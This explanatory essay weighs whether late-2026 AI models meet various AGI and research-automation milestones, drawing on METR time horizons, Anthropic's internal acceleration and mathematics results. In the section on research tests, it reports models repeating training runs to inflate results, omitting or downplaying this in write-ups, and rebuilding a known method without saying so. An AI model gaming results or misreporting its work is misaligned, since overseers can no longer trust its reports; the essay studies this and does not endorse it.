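The public AI models of late 2026 meet the easiest milestone in the ranking, OpenAI's automated research intern, and probably none of the others for coding or research. Whether they count as AGI depends on the definition. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, and one of these models may meet a harder milestone without outsiders knowing.

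| Milestone | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | Met | "Can" sets no success rate |
| Automated Coder (AC) | Not shown, but possibly close | The AI has to replace the whole coding staff |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Not met | 30 times the speed and number, at the best coder's level |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Not met, unless "larger" projects can be quite small | The size of the projects |
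| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR), both versions | Not met | Research taste without human researchers |
| SIAR, TED-AI and ASI | Not met | At least top experts' skill across a whole field or nearly all fields |
| Powerful AI | Not met | "Most relevant fields", and tasks of weeks |
| Charter AGI | Disputed on the weak reading, not met on the strong one | "Outperform" and "most" |
| Superintelligence as Sanders and Casar define it | Probably met, read literally | "A broad range of domains or tasks" |

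### The intern and the 27-hour horizon

METR's time horizons are the most direct evidence on whether AI systems meet the intern milestone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

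OpenAI's definition requires completing well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The best public models should complete a task that takes three eight-hour days, or 24 hours, slightly more than half the time. That is enough to meet the definition, which sets no success rate and allows human direction.

A model may always succeed at some tasks near its 50% horizon and always fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If models with 27-hour horizons follow the same pattern, they can reliably do some three-day tasks, and the definition requires only some.

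AI does much worse on the real work of AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. He estimated that, at an 80% success rate, METR's method would give the same models horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of September 1, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure. This implies that AI reached 80% success at OpenAI only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

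Naam's comparison may overstate the gap. METR's 27 hours is for 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so 26.7 hours looks too high for September. Real requests can also be impossible, and if more than a fifth of them were, every model's 80% horizon would be zero. But OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI systems meet the intern milestone partly because "well-defined" excludes much of the work that people give real interns.

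### Extending the trend

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the time until they reach a given length is:

months = 3.6 × log₂(target length in hours / 27)

| Target | Months at the current rate | Months if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 2 | 4 |
| Working month (160 hours) | 9 | 18 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 22 | 43 |

The last column uses the doubling time that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025. These projections simply extend a trend, with no allowance for anything that might speed it up or slow it down. At the current rate, horizons would be about 590 hours, or nearly four working months, in March 2028, OpenAI's target date for its automated AI researcher.

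The starting point is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in its figures for how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would put METR's latest figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours and move every date in the table by about four months at the current rate.

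Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For longer tasks, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple, which is mildly reassuring for the extrapolation. Nobody knows whether that continues for tasks of several months.

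METR is finding progress harder to measure because its tests are no longer hard enough for the best models. METR (2026) disclosed in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. When it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours on those tasks was unreliable. Longer tasks help, but timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of their work.

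Research also requires judgments that no program can score, so METR added tasks that involve them to its latest tests. It had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz still expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

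No horizon, however long, is enough to establish that an AI meets SC, SAR or powerful AI, because those milestones have conditions that a horizon doesn't measure. An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon could fail half of its year-long coding projects, or be so expensive that a company could run only ten copies, and either would rule out SC. It could also complete projects that people had specified but be very bad at choosing the next one, which would rule out SAR. Powerful AI also has to cover most fields, while METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

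A horizon can also make a job look further from automation than it is. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could divide them up. Much of a year's office work can be divided up in the same way, so an AI with a one-week horizon might do most of it if something kept track of how the pieces fit together.

### Whether AI could replace a company's coders

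Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. That is a lower standard than superhuman coder (SC), which requires a system to equal an AI company's best coder. The people METR has hired to time its tasks average about five years of relevant experience and start without knowing the project.

The best evidence on AC, which only has to replace a company's existing coders, comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz grants that the data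 on public models alone could fit one jump followed by the old rate of progress, but he thinks the evidence from internal models rules that out.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding still deserves some weight, since METR was free to share its overall conclusions and many of its staff hadn't expected them.

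To double the overall pace of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speedup needed. If computing power and algorithms each supplied half of past progress, and computing power kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

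Better algorithms in turn need both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, which is 4 to 9 times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

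Cotra's figure of 10 is below the coding speed-ups of 20 to 32 that the AI Futures Project associates with AC. But her figure covers all research labour, and AI probably speeds up coding more than other research work, so Anthropic may be fairly close to AC. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder speeds up algorithmic progress fivefold. Cotra's figure of two to three is well below that, which is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't have a superhuman coder in-house.

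But AC is about what AI can do without engineers, and all these figures come from people working with AI. If AI makes the engineers 12 times as productive, they would produce about 8% of their current output without it. A company choosing between its engineers and its AI, as in the simpler version of the AC definition, would keep the AI if the AI alone could produce more than that 8%. An AI that makes one serious mistake a week might still fall short, because it might produce almost nothing with nobody there to catch the mistake.

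Better experiments on people working with AI wouldn't settle this either, though they are useful for tracking progress. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing the model.

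Anthropic has its own threshold for what METR measured. A company meets it when AI progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Anthropic stated in the S-1 filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks Anthropic already has. As with OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, a company can meet this one while people still direct the research.

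### Tests of research ability

SAR requires AI to choose and carry out research without human researchers. The most demanding public test of this is Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. It measures whether AI can invent a training method as good as a recent human one it has never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

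Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to improve on a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and try again. Sol's best method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar running times. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

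Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better, and their working notes show that they knew this was a problem. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out. This may be a bigger obstacle to SAR than the low scores, since nobody would be left to check the claims of an AI that replaced a research staff.

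Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so testing them couldn't show whether they would have invented the method. Even so, they didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short, even with the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them.

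InnovationEval compares AI with one successful human project, which is a hard standard. Most human attempts to invent a training method probably fail too, and a typical researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might not have done better than Sol. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI is worse than the median researcher, but good evidence that AI has not reached SAR, which requires matching the best researcher.

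Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used expert judgment instead of a score. They gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article on two such case studies, argues that most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with verifiable answers and so can't show whether AI research is close to automation. Two cases is a small sample, and a project's authors may prefer their own approach. Still, the result is what one would expect from a system that implements well but lacks research taste.

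*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, gave a much better result. AI agents worked as alignment researchers on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Anthropic's agents had a score to improve and Kirgis and colleagues' agents didn't, which probably explains part of the difference in results. It can't explain all of it, because InnovationEval had a score too. Anthropic's agents worked on small models, where experiments take little compute, so they could try many methods and keep the best. People had also already identified the failures and worked out how to measure them, which is much of the research. The agents at Epoch AI had to improve a method that was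 already strong, and testing an idea took a training run that used a lot of compute.

What Anthropic's agents did might already count as larger research projects under human supervision, if OpenAI's 2028 target is read loosely enough. If the target means succeeding at month-long projects half the time, 27 hours is far too short. SAR is further away, since people chose the questions in all three studies and the agents still did poorly in two of them.

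### Powerful AI clause by clause

Anthropic forecast powerful AI for late 2026 or early 2027, so the period it named has begun. Amodei's definition asks for intelligence beyond a Nobel Prize winner's in most relevant fields, and he gives proving unsolved theorems as one example. AI has clearly done that:

- On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.
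- In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization.
- The same month brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI and probably the most famous result of all.

Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the October model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It made progress on 372 open problems, about 9% of the total. No mathematician has ever made progress on that many open problems in one batch, although a 9% success rate would be terrible for an employee doing routine work.

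AI meets the intelligence clause in mathematics and perhaps programming, but there is no comparable evidence for most of the other fields on Amodei's list. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because software can check a proof within minutes if it is written in the right form. A biologist may need months of experiments to find out whether an idea is right, and there is no test for whether a novel is good. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines on which leading models scored below 10% when it came out in January 2025. That score shows impressive breadth, but the exam's questions have known answers, so it doesn't test whether a model can make the kind of discovery that wins a Nobel Prize.

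The interface clause is stricter, requiring more skill at remote work than the most capable humans have. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The tasks came from only one research organisation, but a system better than the best humans at all remote work should meet its standard.

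Whether the models meet the autonomy clause depends on whether "weeks" refers to the time a human would need for the task or the time the AI spends working. By the first measure, a 27-hour horizon covers hours and days but not weeks. For the second, Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes a good example, the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents were translating and completing known mathematics, and a program could check every step. A smart employee also has to manage weeks of work without such checks.

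The Fermat project is also relevant to the clause about cooperation, since it shows dozens of copies working together on one problem. Amodei's essay describes millions of copies, a number it linked to the size of the computer clusters he expected by about 2027. This is harder to check, because AI companies don't publish how many copies of their best models they could run. The speed requirement is easier to meet. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and Amodei estimated that models were already fast enough in 2024.

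Even with enough chips to run millions of copies of today's systems, a company wouldn't have powerful AI, because the copies would be very good at mathematics and programming but would still need a manager. The forecast could still come true, since Greenblatt's test for calling it clearly false doesn't apply until July 2027.

### Who says AGI is here

Some people said AGI had arrived well before late 2026. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen said that OpenAI's o3 model was AGI. He suggested that readers ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be, but he offered no formal test. In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that existing AI qualified as AGI. They defined general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of ability, and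 didn't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no human has either.

That point about intelligence is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone whose plan depends on AI doing people's jobs, because a system can be as broadly intelligent as a person and still need correcting every few hours. METR defines AGI as the automation of most non-physical work at an expert level, which includes projects that take several months. The models of late 2026 clearly don't meet that definition.

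*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks, Bengio and others, is the best-known attempt to put a number on AGI, and it also places GPT-5 short of AGI. It gives up to 10 points for each of ten cognitive abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Averaging understates how serious that zero is, since a geometric mean would make GPT-5's overall score zero as well.

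GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its successors should score higher. The gains can't come from mathematics, where GPT-5 already had all ten points, so even proving the Riemann hypothesis brings AI no closer to AGI on this definition. Agents can now keep notes between sessions, but Hendrycks and colleagues count that as a way around missing memory. An AI that properly remembered conversations from days earlier would be a big step toward AGI as they define it.

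Where today's models fall on DeepMind's scale depends on the threshold for "most tasks". They are probably better than the median skilled adult at more than half of cognitive tasks, which would make them at least Competent AGI if "most" means more than half. If it means the very high percentage that Morris and colleagues expected, they could still be Emerging AGI.

The weak reading of OpenAI's charter is the most debatable case, since it only requires AI to outperform the average worker at over half of paid non-physical work. Hong's result is evidence against this, although Epoch AI's standard is probably well above the average worker's. If being much faster and cheaper counts as outperforming, a reasonable person could say that AI meets the weak reading, while another could point to all the work that employers still pay people to do. Measurements can't settle the question until someone defines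 "outperform". AI is far from meeting the strong reading, which requires months of unsupervised work and the use of robots.

The Sanders and Casar definition of superintelligence is easier to meet than most of these definitions of AGI. Models that beat skilled programmers and answer most of Humanity's Last Exam arguably already match people in "a broad range of domains or tasks", so the ban, read literally, would cover products that people use every day.
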